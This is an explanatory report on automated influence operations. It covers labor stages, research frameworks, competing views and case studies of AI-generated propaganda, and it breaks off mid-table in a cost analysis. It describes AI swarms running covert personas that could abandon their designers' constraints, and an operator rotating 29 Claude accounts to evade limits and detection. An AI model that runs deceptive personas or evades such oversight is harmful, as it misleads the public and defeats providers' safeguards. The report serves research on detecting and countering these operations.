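# Which parts of automated influence operations still depend on human labor, and for how long

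## What an influence operation is and the work it takes

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to shape what a group of people believe or do, usually by someone who conceals their role. Governments, political parties and activists run such operations, as do private firms that sell them as a service. The concealment distinguishes an influence operation from advertising, lobbying or diplomacy, where a sponsor may push the same message under its own name. Lies are common but not essential. John Kelly, head of the network-analysis company Graphika, told the US Senate Intelligence Committee that a propaganda outfit publishes mostly facts so that people take it seriously, and can then "slip in the wrong thing at exactly the right time."

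Published definitions differ slightly in scope. *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes influence operations as efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, uses a wider definition in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It covers efforts to change behavior as well as beliefs, whether they target individuals or groups.

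Influence operations have long needed many people. In testimony to the Senate committee, Roy Godson and Thomas Rid estimated that there were more than 10,000 disinformation operations during the Cold War, with about 15,000 people working on them at the peak. AI models can now do some of that work. How much this changes influence operations depends on which parts of the work had limited them, and researchers disagree about that.

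### Six stages of work

In an invented example, a government wants to turn people in a neighboring country against a planned undersea power cable without revealing where the campaign comes from. The work falls into six stages, which often run at the same time.

*Planning and supervision* comes first. A manager picks an audience, such as the fishing towns along a coast, and a theme, such as higher bills or damaged fishing grounds. The manager also sets a budget, assigns tasks, checks the results and reports to the sponsor. For *content*, one person writes posts, comments and articles, and another makes images or translates. For *accounts*, a staff member opens social media accounts and invents personas, the people who seem to own them. One persona might be a retired fisherman and another a schoolteacher. Each needs a plausible daily life, and a replacement when the platform removes it.

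*Distribution* means getting the material in front of real people, for instance by posting in local groups or buying ads. *Conversation with targets* means answering when a resident replies to the schoolteacher's post, and perhaps keeping up a private exchange for weeks. *Access through real people* means, for example, persuading the editor of a regional newspaper to print the schoolteacher's article, or talking a real resident into holding a rally.

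Investigators have built their own stage models for a different purpose. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, Carnegie Endowment, 2023) sets out an "Online Operations Kill Chain" to help defenders find the earliest point at which they could break an operation. The model is also meant to cover fraud, espionage and trafficking. Its ten phases are acquiring assets, disguising assets, gathering information, coordinating and planning, testing platform defenses, evading detection, indiscriminate engagement, targeted engagement, compromising assets and enabling longevity. Five of these (acquiring, disguising, testing, evading and enabling longevity) mostly belong to the accounts stage. Targeted engagement spans three of the six stages, because it includes running ads, messaging possible recruits and submitting articles to real news outlets. Compromising assets,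 which means breaking into accounts or systems, has no counterpart among the six.

Nimmo and Hutchins's kill chain has no phase for writing. They limited it to behavior that investigators can observe or show with high confidence, and writing mostly happens out of sight. When they applied the model to PeaceData, a fake news site that Russian operators ran in 2020, they classified hiring native-language authors under evading detection.

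The model in *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is closer to the six stages. It runs through reconnaissance, infrastructure, content, deployment, amplification, trolling (which its researchers compare to hand-to-hand combat) and "actualization", when targets change their minds or act. Actualization is a result rather than a task that staff perform. Neither model has a separate stage for editors, influencers and others who lend an operation their standing. An analysis of labor needs one because a manager can't simply assign their work.

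### The Internet Research Agency

One of the best-documented influence operations from before generative AI was run by the Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg company that the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin funded. Much of the detail comes from a District of Columbia grand jury's indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), and so consists of allegations. In *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* (2018), the US Department of Justice said that the indictment did not include an allegation that the agency had altered the outcome of the 2016 election.

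According to the indictment, the agency employed hundreds of people under a management group, with departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimization, information technology and finance. Its American department, the "translator project", started by April 2014 and had more than 80 employees by July 2016. The agency was part of a larger effort, Project Lakhta, which also targeted audiences in Russia and other countries. By September 2016 the agency's monthly budget for Lakhta exceeded 73 million rubles, or $1.25 million. A later criminal complaint, announced in *Russian National Charged with Interfering in U.S. Political System* (2018), put the project's proposed budget at more than $35 million from January 2016 to June 2018. That is about the same monthly rate, and only a portion of the money went toward the United States.

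Former employees and leaked documents describe the daily routine. The Senate Intelligence Committee cited press accounts of a staff of about 400 in 2015, working 12-hour shifts. One employee, Ludmila Savchuk, described a quota per shift of five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. Managers sent "technical tasks" with the day's themes and the conclusion commenters should reach. Pay ran from about $700 a month to about $1,000 for staff who wrote in English, although another former employee said the Facebook department earned double. If all 400 had earned $1,000, wages would have totaled $400,000 a month, or about a third of the 2016 Lakhta budget. The comparison is rough, because the figures are from different years and managers and technicians presumably earned more, but it suggests that most of the money may not have gone to routine writing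 and posting.

The agency's output also supports this. Russian journalists cited by the committee reported that the American department was posting more than 1,000 pieces of content a week by the summer of 2016. For a staff of 80, that is about a dozen pieces per person per week, far below Savchuk's quota in another department, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of work. The committee concluded that the staff put most of their effort into making personas credible, largely through harmless posts that would appeal to like-minded users. Only about 7 percent of the agency's Facebook posts and 6 percent of its tweets mentioned Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton by name.

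All six stages appear in the grand jury's account:

- **Planning and supervision.** Two employees toured nine US states in June 2014 to gather intelligence. In September 2016 a reviewer faulted the person who ran a Facebook group called Secured Borders for too few posts against Clinton.
- **Content.** Staff whom the agency called specialists wrote about American politics in day and night shifts, to match US time zones.
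- **Accounts.** The specialists created hundreds of social media accounts, while the IT department rented servers in the United States to hide where the users were.
- **Distribution.** The agency spent thousands of dollars a month on ads. Those for one set of Florida rallies reached more than 59,000 Facebook users, of whom about 8,300 clicked.
- **Conversation with targets.** Staff posing as Americans messaged activists, and one in Texas advised them to concentrate on "purple states."
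- **Access through real people.** The personas asked administrators of large political groups to advertise rallies, sent press releases to more than thirty media outlets, and paid a man or woman in Florida to play Clinton in a prison uniform.

The people in this story played three roles. The specialists were *operators*, who do the routine work of writing, posting and running accounts. *Managers* decided what the operators should do and judged whether they had done it. The activists, group administrators and editors were *intermediaries*, real people or outlets with an audience or standing of their own, through whom an operation reaches others. Most intermediaries are not on a payroll, and many do not know whom they are helping. A few people have more than one role. PeaceData's freelance writers did an operator's job without knowing who paid them, and they also became intermediaries when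 the site's staff asked them to share their articles with their own networks.

### What makes a stage a bottleneck

The bottleneck is the stage whose expansion would most increase what the whole operation achieves, regardless of how many people work in it. One could find it by expanding each stage in turn by the same proportion, leaving the other five unchanged, and comparing the gains in the final result.

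In the power cable example, suppose that ten writers together produce 100 posts a day and that two real people see each post. That comes to 6,000 views in a thirty-day month. One colleague gets one article a month into a regional newspaper with 40,000 readers. Ten percent more posts would add 600 views a month, while ten percent more newspaper articles would add 4,000 readers on average. Access is therefore the bottleneck, even though content takes ten times the staff. If software replaced all ten writers and produced the same posts, the sponsor would save ten salaries but reach the same number of people.

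The answer also depends on the operation's purpose. Leonid Volkov, a Russian opposition politician quoted by the Senate committee, thought Russian trolling aimed to make online discussion so unpleasant that normal people would stay away. Posting a large volume of comments is enough for that purpose, and the number of writers or accounts could well limit such an operation. A large volume of comments that nobody reads does little for an operation meant to change a vote in parliament.

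Arguments about automation often fail to distinguish whether a task *uses labor*, whether it *can be automated yet*, and whether it *limits the operation's results*. Each claim needs different evidence. Payroll records can show whether a task uses labor, and a test can show whether the technology available at a given date can automate it. Only a comparison of results with more and less of the task can show whether it limits them. Commenting at the Internet Research Agency used a great deal of labor, and AI models can now write comments, but neither fact shows that more comments would have won the agency more influence. Conversely, a sponsor may insist on approving the budget in person, which rules out automating that task, even though the approval takes an hour a month and delays nothing.

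Axios reported in 2021 that CSET researchers had studied the language model GPT-3 and found that no existing autonomous system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency. The finding covered only what AI could automate at the time, though it is easily mistaken for a finding about which of the agency's departments had mattered to its results.

### How researchers measure spread

Researchers usually compare the results of influence operations using Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020), which sorts operations into six categories by how far their content has traveled. It relies on evidence that outsiders can observe and check, because investigators seldom know what an operation was trying to achieve.

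| Category | How far the operation has spread | The power-cable example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Posts circulate in a single Facebook group for fishermen |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Fishermen share the posts on Telegram too, or parents' groups on Facebook pick them up |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Fishermen, parents and pensioners pass the claims around on three networks |
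| Four | Mainstream media amplify it outside social media | A national newspaper repeats the claim about damaged fishing grounds |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for parliament uses the claim in a speech |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The energy ministry suspends the project |

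The Breakout Scale's categories track the kind of spread more than its size. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025), a comparison of six frameworks by a Brussels research group, notes that the scale gives more weight to reach than to harm, and that it relies on the number of platforms, whereas other frameworks use detailed figures on views and shares. An operation can therefore publish a lot and still get a low category. Anthropic placed a network of about 70 fake news sites in Category Two, although it had published at least 8,913 articles. The call for violence in Category Six is an exception, since it concerns the content rather than its spread. EU DisinfoLab also found that all six frameworks involve some speculation about cause and effect. A Category Four rating shows that newspapers carried a claim, but not whether readers believed it.

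According to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026), the scale suits operations that seek mass attention but is limited for those that work through relationships or enter a community slowly. Suppose the schoolteacher persona spends six months in private messages with two advisers at the energy ministry, and both come to oppose the cable. The scale may register nothing until the ministry acts. A low category is therefore poor evidence that an operation that depends on conversation has failed, though it is good evidence of failure for one that floods social media.

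### What investigators can and cannot see

AI companies and social media platforms see different parts of an operation. Anthropic may catch one while the operators are still using Claude to plan the campaign, choose targets and write the material. Once the operation goes live, Anthropic has to rely on other companies' data, outside researchers and press reports. A platform usually notices it only when the content is already circulating. Nimmo and Hutchins add that platforms can more consistently see the technical infrastructure behind accounts on their own services, while independent researchers can more easily follow an operation's behavior across platforms.

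AI companies see only part of how an operation produces its content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes operators who combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and who may use different companies' models at different points in the work. Companies may miss some use entirely, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker cannot watch what users do with it or ban them. Goldstein and colleagues expected in 2023 that propagandists would turn to such models, and that governments might build their own. Platforms can still catch the resulting posts, but an operation that runs on a private model and also avoids detection by the platforms will not appear in AI companies' or platforms' reports.

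These gaps bias the evidence in more than one direction. Careless operations are presumably easier to catch, so the public record probably underrepresents the most skillful ones. But Anthropic publishes its most notable and novel cases, which it warns are not typical, and this selection makes the average operator look more inventive than he or she is. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no engagement from real people, but in several cases this was partly because the company had banned the accounts before the operation could build an audience.

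The evidence on labor is weaker still. An AI company's records show the tasks given to its model but not phone calls to editors, meetings with the sponsor or cash payments, so they tend to exaggerate how much of an operation AI performs. Platforms can count accounts but not the people running them, and a hundred accounts could be the work of fifty employees or one person with good software. Reliable headcounts come late, from courts, leaks and former staff. The indictment of the Internet Research Agency, for example, appeared in February 2018, almost four years after its American department opened.

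## Three views of what limits these operations

Reliable headcounts are rare, so researchers have mostly had to reason about what cheaper labor would change, and their predictions differ widely. In the power cable example, 100 posts a day with two readers each brought in 6,000 views a month. Suppose software writes 10,000 posts a day at no cost. If each post still finds two readers, the total rises to 600,000 views a month. If people in the fishing towns already read as much about the cable as they care to, the total stays near 6,000, and at most one post in fifty finds a reader. If the operation's influence came from the article in the regional newspaper, the sponsor needs a second friendly editor to have more effect, and extra posts don't provide one.

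On the *labor view*, staff time was the main limit on influence operations, and AI agents are removing it. (An AI agent is an AI model that plans a series of actions and carries them out with software tools, needing little or no prompting between steps.) On the *reach view*, the main limit was always the difficulty of winning a real audience, so cheaper labor changes little. On the *access view*, the lasting limits are the need for judgment, trust and the cooperation of real people. These names are shorthand for longer arguments, and some researchers have contributed to more than one.

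### The labor view

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) makes an early and detailed case for the labor view. The paper followed a workshop with 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy. It identifies three limits on what an operation's content can achieve: the operation's resources, the quality of its messages, and how easily others detect it. Staff affect all three, because a sponsor can afford only so many writers, foreign writers misuse slang, and repeated text exposes a network of accounts.

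Two years later, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument from writing to whole operations. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time and pursue shared goals while varying what they say. The agents also adapt to people's responses in real time, need minimal human oversight, and can work across platforms. The article appeared in *Science* in January 2026. In *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a University of British Columbia news item, Schroeder said the danger was less false content than "synthetic consensus", an engineered illusion that everyone agrees.

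Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. What an operation achieves depends on how much it puts out, how well the material suits its audience, how fast it adapts, and how long it escapes detection.
2. When people do the work, wages, skills and working hours limit all four.
3. AI models can do this work far more cheaply, and groups of AI agents could do it around the clock with little supervision.
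4. Other requirements, such as a way to distribute the material and an audience open to it, hold operations back less than staff time does.

*Conclusion:* AI is removing the main limit, so operations will become more numerous, larger and more effective.

The case for premise 2 includes risk as well as cost. Goldstein and colleagues describe a news site that Russian military intelligence ran under the name Inside Syria Media Center. Its invented journalists began to plagiarize one another, and an editor who had received one of their articles noticed and began investigating. Hiring real freelancers, as PeaceData did, was also risky because some of them looked into who was employing them. A model that writes long articles in seconds removes the temptation to copy and the need to hire strangers. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates AI-run campaigns, restates the premise more bluntly: human operators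 were "expensive, slow, and difficult to scale."

In support of premise 3, Goldstein and colleagues could already cite individuals doing the work of a team. One student submitted AI-written comments to an Idaho consultation on Medicaid, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. A researcher posted more than 30,000 AI-generated messages on 4chan. Both cases are evidence about volume and plausibility, but neither shows that anyone changed their mind.

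Goldstein and colleagues set out seven possible changes, grouped by who runs operations, how they behave and what they publish:

| Area | Possible change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | More, and more varied, propagandists | Cheaper text makes operations attractive to more people |
| Actors | Firms for hire become more important | Firms that automate writing may gain an edge |
| Behavior | Campaigns grow larger | Automated writing is easier to scale |
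| Behavior | Existing tactics become cheaper | For example, testing content on one platform before spreading it to others |
| Behavior | New tactics appear | Models can hold personal conversations in real time |
| Content | Messages become more credible and persuasive | Models may know the target's language and culture better than the staff |
| Content | Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Models can word each message differently |

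They were highly confident only that language models would be useful for influence operations and described the details as possibilities. None of the seven is a forecast of how many real people will see the material.

The labor view implies that if routine labor became free, small groups would run operations that once took a government, and an operation could keep thousands of personas active for years. It also implies that results would improve, with more authentic engagement (views, replies and shares from real people outside the operation) and more operations in the higher categories of the Breakout Scale. The real test is whether results improve, because the number of operations could rise even if they achieved nothing. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* suggests that Russian operators probably believe their work has an impact and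 keep investing for that reason, whether or not outsiders can measure one. On a Lawfare podcast, Thomas Rid described a feedback loop in which fear of influence operations draws more contractors into the business.

Premise 4 is the weakest, and it goes further than Goldstein and colleagues do. They call cost "one limitation" on the people who run campaigns. They also say that a propagandist who uses a language model needs a capable model, access to it, a means of distribution and a susceptible audience. Being able to generate text cheaply meets at most the first two needs. They add that better models might bring diminishing returns if most operations rely on many short posts aimed at people with limited attention.

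Schroeder, Cha and colleagues address distribution more directly. They expect agents to map social networks, find receptive communities, win followers, and test many versions of a message to see which spreads. Their main historical example is the Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter in 2016, when 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the agency's posts and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues take this as a sign of the "cost, cadence, and iteration limits" of human staff, while noting that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. But it could equally be a sign that few people wanted to read the posts, in which case faster staff would not have helped much. They also say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. Jonas Kunst, who led the work with Schroeder, said in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated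 AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026) that the team was not predicting outcomes, but that such systems clearly "lower the cost of influence."

### The reach view

Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. Two of them returned to the subject after the elections of 2024: Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that AI had mattered much less than traditional sources of influence, such as politicians who were willing to lie. Their argument has four premises:

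1. Information has no effect unless people see it, and people have limited attention.
2. Misleading material is already plentiful, and how much of it people consume depends on how much they want.
3. AI lowers the cost of making material but not the cost of reaching people, and it can hardly make an unknown source trustworthy.
4. Even when political messages reach people, they rarely change views or votes by much.

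*Conclusion:* The main limit lies outside the work that AI makes cheaper, so automation will change little in what operations achieve.

Simon and Altay are the clearest holders of any of the three views, because they call being seen "the main bottleneck". Premise 2 is based on research finding that a small, very active minority consumes most misinformation. These people go looking for false stories, often because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans, and not because they have special access to them. Most other people get their news from a few familiar outlets and would never see an improved piece of propaganda.

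Simon, Altay and Mercier apply similar reasoning to quality. AI can also help journalists, and people see far more reliable content than misleading content. For misinformation to come out ahead, they write, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news. Simon and Altay also give an example of the role of trust. A poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a high-quality video from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

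Premise 4 rests on a large body of research on political advertising. In one experiment that Simon and Altay cite, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. An influence operation is unlikely to get that much exposure.

If routine labor became free, holders of the reach view would expect far more posts but roughly the same audience. Sponsors would save on wages, but most of the new material would go unnoticed. Simon and Altay allow that AI-generated content might have more effect where little other information is available, for instance on an obscure topic. The 2023 essay also warns that its evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, so the effects could be larger elsewhere.

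Some of the argument fits misinformation better than influence operations. Demand for false stories may be limited to a minority, but the Internet Research Agency put most of its effort into harmless posts that like-minded users would enjoy, and demand for those is much wider. Such an operation still has to compete with entertainment and ordinary political chat for attention, but it can introduce its message later.

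The bigger problem is with premise 3. It fairly described AI as a writing tool, but an agent that joins groups, answers replies and builds a following also handles distribution and conversation. In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier mention chatbots that pose as real people, form relationships at scale and then feed their contacts misinformation. They called this "entirely speculative" and left it out of their analysis.

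The 2025 paper's discussion of relationships between people and AI mainly covers AI companions that users know to be artificial. Simon and Altay argue that even romantic partners seldom change each other's politics, so a chatbot is unlikely to do better. This comparison is weaker than it looks because people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves little to change, and because a persona in an influence operation conceals its purpose and the fact that it is artificial.

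Their argument about cost is stronger. They accept that conversations with AI models can shift opinions, but point out that the experiments showing this paid their participants. They also cite Chen and colleagues, who found that AI could match human persuaders when people had to listen, but that traditional campaign methods were much easier to scale. This was the case in 2025 and may change.

### The access view

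No single work sets out the access view in full, so it has to be pieced together from research on different subjects. The most complete statement is in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a paper on risks in Africa with case studies of Mali and Ethiopia. Schroeder and Kunst, who led the earlier paper on swarms, also co-wrote this one. As of October 2026, they and their colleagues saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first, because effective ones "still depend on locally embedded networks."

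*Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which real people with verified accounts spread messages that AI has generated centrally. Freedman and Williams studied state-led information campaigns in four settings, including the 2019 Kashmir crisis and the Russia-Ukraine conflict, and found that such campaigns are hard for their initiators to control. OpenAI said in 2024 that AI can change operators' tools but does not change the operators, according to Farooq's *Content Warfare* (2024).

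The combined argument is:

1. A message has most effect when a person or outlet that the audience already trusts passes it on.
2. That trust belongs to real people and institutions with a history, and software cannot produce it on demand.
3. Winning their cooperation, and knowing what to ask of them, takes people with local knowledge and political judgment.
4. Sponsors want control over a secret operation and will not leave its main decisions to a system they cannot check.

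*Conclusion:* Judgment, trust and cooperation will still limit operations after AI has taken over the routine work.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues give a reason for premise 1. In 2025, an estimated 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet, compared with 74 percent worldwide. In a survey of 38 African countries, radio was the most widely used source of news. A claim that starts online therefore reaches much of the public through journalists, teachers, religious leaders and radio hosts. Schroeder and colleagues connect this to the "two-step flow", a 1955 theory that the media influence most people through better-informed acquaintances. The reason is weaker in countries where nearly everyone is online, although Simon and Altay's example of the BBC suggests that trusted sources matter there too.

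Language offers some support for premise 3. AI models perform worse in many African languages than in English, and a grammatical sentence may still be politically tone-deaf. But Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn against relying on this weakness for protection, because the shortage of data that causes it also makes it harder for platforms to detect operations in those languages.

On control, Goldstein and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a propagandist must either trust a model to avoid detectable errors or pay someone to monitor it. More capable agents may make this problem worse. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues divide AI-enabled operations into four levels. At the first, people use AI to write and translate. At the second, people direct a set of AI-generated personas. At the third, agents change messages and targets in response to feedback, with less supervision. At the fourth, agents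 also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. Each higher level saves labor but leaves fewer decisions to the sponsor. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues add that large groups of agents might develop their own norms and abandon their designers' constraints.

The access view implies that if routine labor became free, operators would lose their jobs while managers, recruiters and local specialists kept theirs. Money would move from writers to influencers and other intermediaries. Sponsors with local networks would gain the most, and these are generally domestic governments and parties rather than foreign ones. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues think that the most immediate risk in African states affected by conflict may come from domestic governments and their challengers. Freedman and Williams likewise found that information campaigns were less likely to influence foreign audiences than domestic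 ones. Neither of the other views implies a difference between domestic and foreign sponsors, so it would be useful to look for one.

Premise 3 is the weakest part of the access view. The recruiter doesn't have to be a real person, even though the intermediary does. The Internet Research Agency messaged group administrators and activists as invented Americans, and an AI agent can write messages too. *Puppets or partners?* describes an "autopilot" mode in which AI picks divisive issues and drafts instructions for the human participants with minimal human intervention. Such an operation would need many real people to spread its messages but very few staff to manage them.

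The premise about control is also weaker than it seems. Freedman and Williams studied campaigns from 2013 to 2023, when people did most of the work. If those campaigns were hard to control, then sponsors have already put up with that problem in contractors, and some may put up with it in software.

### Where the views are compatible, and where they part

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the six stages together. The labor view is mostly about content, accounts and routine conversation, the reach view is about distribution, and the access view is about planning and the real people who provide access. All three could be right about the same operation. AI could replace nearly all of its writers without adding to its audience, and its results could still depend on a manager and two friendly editors. The labor view would then be right about staffing costs, the reach view about the limits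 of mass posting, and the access view about what the sponsor should pay for next.

The bottleneck can also move. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect that if AI-written posts fill people's feeds, users and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a co-author, told UBC that falling trust in unknown voices "could empower celebrities". If so, operations will need intermediaries more as AI removes the labor limit.

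The reach view explains little about operations that do not need to win an audience, such as a campaign to harass a journalist. Some operations may hardly need human readers. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites with few visitors. They think it is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training AI models.

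Four disagreements remain about operations that do try to persuade the public. One is whether staff time ever limited output that mattered. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detected loss of credibility in a survey experiment. That suggests staff time had limited its output, but not that the extra articles influenced anyone. The Alliance for Securing Democracy doubts that Russia needs volume in the United States, arguing that existing divisions need only "a nudge here or there." The best evidence would come from operations that greatly increased their output without hiring, if investigators could also see how real people responded.

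Researchers also disagree about whether AI agents can win an audience. The swarm paper predicts that they will learn from feedback until they find what works, while Simon and Altay think limited attention and distrust of unknown sources will stop most of them. Simulations alone cannot settle this. *IO Factory* can follow a campaign from start to finish, but its results describe simulated people.

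Cheap automated conversation might let an operation avoid competing for mass attention, since a persona that talks privately with one official only has to reach that official. This would matter only if strangers reply without being paid, keep talking, and change their views or behavior as a result. If they do, the reach view could be wrong about private messages even if it is right about public posts.

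The last disagreement is over whether AI can replace sponsors and intermediaries. Somebody has to want the operation, so the sponsor's role can shrink to providing a goal and a budget but cannot disappear. It is less clear whether intermediaries can be replaced. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect agents to settle into communities for long periods, and a persona that has been helpful in a fishermen's group for three years may have earned some standing of its own. Whether AI can replace trusted local intermediaries may therefore depend partly on how long platforms take to find and remove such accounts.

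## Writing content, and what automating it saves

Of the six stages, writing content is probably where AI has replaced the most human work. By 2026, individuals and small firms were using AI models to produce thousands of articles and posts, sometimes with no sign that anyone had read them before they went out. People still decided what the material should argue. Automation saves a lot on each post but can save little on a whole campaign, because some operations never spent much on writing.

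### How much of the writing AI now does

A French digital advertising agency, LKM Company, ran the network of about 70 fake news sites that Anthropic rated Category Two. The agency registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025, and the sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and produced others by rewriting real journalists' stories with a political slant to suit each country. It sometimes gave the same story opposite slants for different audiences. Every request specified a fixed format and length, so software could publish the results automatically. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

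People at the agency chose the countries and the slants, which changed with the client. Anthropic does not mention an editor checking the articles, though someone could have read them after Claude wrote them. Investigators saw signs of a customer's interest in only one subject, Congo, which accounted for 318 articles, less than 4 percent of the total. Some of the rest may have served other clients. But the agency also designed its articles to raise the sites' search rankings, and a site that poses as a local newspaper needs plenty of ordinary news.

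One person in Bangladesh's Gaibandha District automated nearly the whole process. A custom program used Claude to write fabricated news in Bengali, in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Other software turned the results into audio and video, and a second script scheduled the videos on YouTube well in advance. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which is about 100 batches.

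The system's owner did most of their work at the start. They chose to support the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, and picked the opponents to smear. The stories had to be "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to follow. After that the system needed little supervision, although its owner kept switching among 29 Claude accounts to get around limits and avoid detection.

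The Kenyan case involved more routine human work. One person asked Claude for posts in batches of 50. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. The person supplied the talking points, the hashtags and often a first draft, so Claude mainly made the posts sound like spontaneous remarks by ordinary Kenyans. Some batches were in an easy-to-copy format, which suggests that a person still did the posting. The same template was also used to advertise retail brands.

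AI did not choose the cause in either case, but the cases differ in how often somebody had to make a decision. The Kenyan user made one decision for every 50 posts, while the Bangladeshi user wrote the decisions into a program that reused them about 100 times.

Larger organizations have kept more of their staff. Anthropic found four people who used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media. They used it as a sub-editor in newsrooms that professionals still ran, and each could produce far more than one person working alone. At a radio station in the Central African Republic, a Russian coordinator supplied the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts. The station still had human writers, and the coordinator used Claude to grade their articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

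The Social Design Agency, a Russian PR firm that runs influence campaigns for the Kremlin, also seems to employ many people. In May 2026 the UK sanctioned 49 of them, including writers, translators and video makers, according to *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026). The sanctions list doesn't show how much of the writing they still do themselves.

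An earlier leak suggests that the agency had automated its commenting by 2024. VSquare, an investigative outlet, reported that the agency claimed 33.9 million comments in the first four months of that year, while its records listed eight commentators. Writing that many by hand would have required about 35,000 comments a day from each of them. The agency may have inflated the figure to impress its sponsors, but it also employed a "bot farm operator". It still had cartoonists, though, and one project for Germany and France set quotas of 60 cartoons and 180 memes.

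### One site before and after AI

Cases like these show what people can produce with AI but not what they would have produced without it. The best evidence on that comes from DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet until the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analyzed 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023, using a nearly complete record of its posts that they had collected before the exposure.

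Until September 20, 2023, the site's staff copied stories word for word from a few outlets, mainly the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and at most replaced the outlet's name with the site's. From that date, the stories had new wording but the same facts, quotations and pictures as articles published elsewhere that day, largely by Fox News and Russian state media. One of the first reworded stories included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

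After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues used the busier part of the earlier period as the baseline, because the site had slowed in the two months before the switch and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the gain. They could not rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time.

The site also drew on a wider range of sources, since AI could translate Russian articles and add a partisan slant to mainstream ones. A measure of how many topics a typical article mixes rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects. Articles also dealt more with guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

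To test quality, Wack and colleagues took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the author's main claim. The older ones had a slightly larger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Professional partisan writers wrote the older articles, so AI was matching a fairly high standard. The readers were paid survey participants, though, and the study didn't measure how many people would have chosen to read either set of articles.

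The site's owners saved less labor than readers might infer from the numbers. Copying an article takes only a minute or two, so AI did not replace a large staff of writers. It gave the owners original wording, which made the copying harder to spot, and control over the slant. It also did part of the editor's job by scoring candidate articles for importance. The owners presumably published those with the highest scores, although Wack and colleagues could not tell whether software or a person made the final choice.

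Nobody seems to have checked the results carefully. Skipping human review saved money, but several articles went out with the AI model's notes still attached, including a note that the text favored Republicans and Trump. These notes helped the researchers date the change and reconstruct the instructions.

Publishing 2.4 times as many articles probably did not bring DC Weekly 2.4 times as much influence. The site's purpose was to make more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, look respectable. One of them, which claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress. Wack and colleagues think the thousands of other articles served mainly as a backdrop. The site needed enough of these articles to be convincing, but there is no evidence that adding more helped the invented stories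 spread further.

### What a single post costs

How much money AI saves depends mainly on how much checking people still do. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares paying employees to write every short social media post with having a language model draft the posts and an employee review and approve each one, perhaps after a light edit.

The cost of a post written by hand is the hourly wage divided by the number of posts a person writes in an hour:

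*cost by hand = w ÷ L*

With AI, each draft has two costs, the reviewer's time and the price of generating it. Some drafts are useless, so the total has to be divided by the share that the operation can use:

*cost with AI = (w ÷ αL + c) ÷ p*

| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
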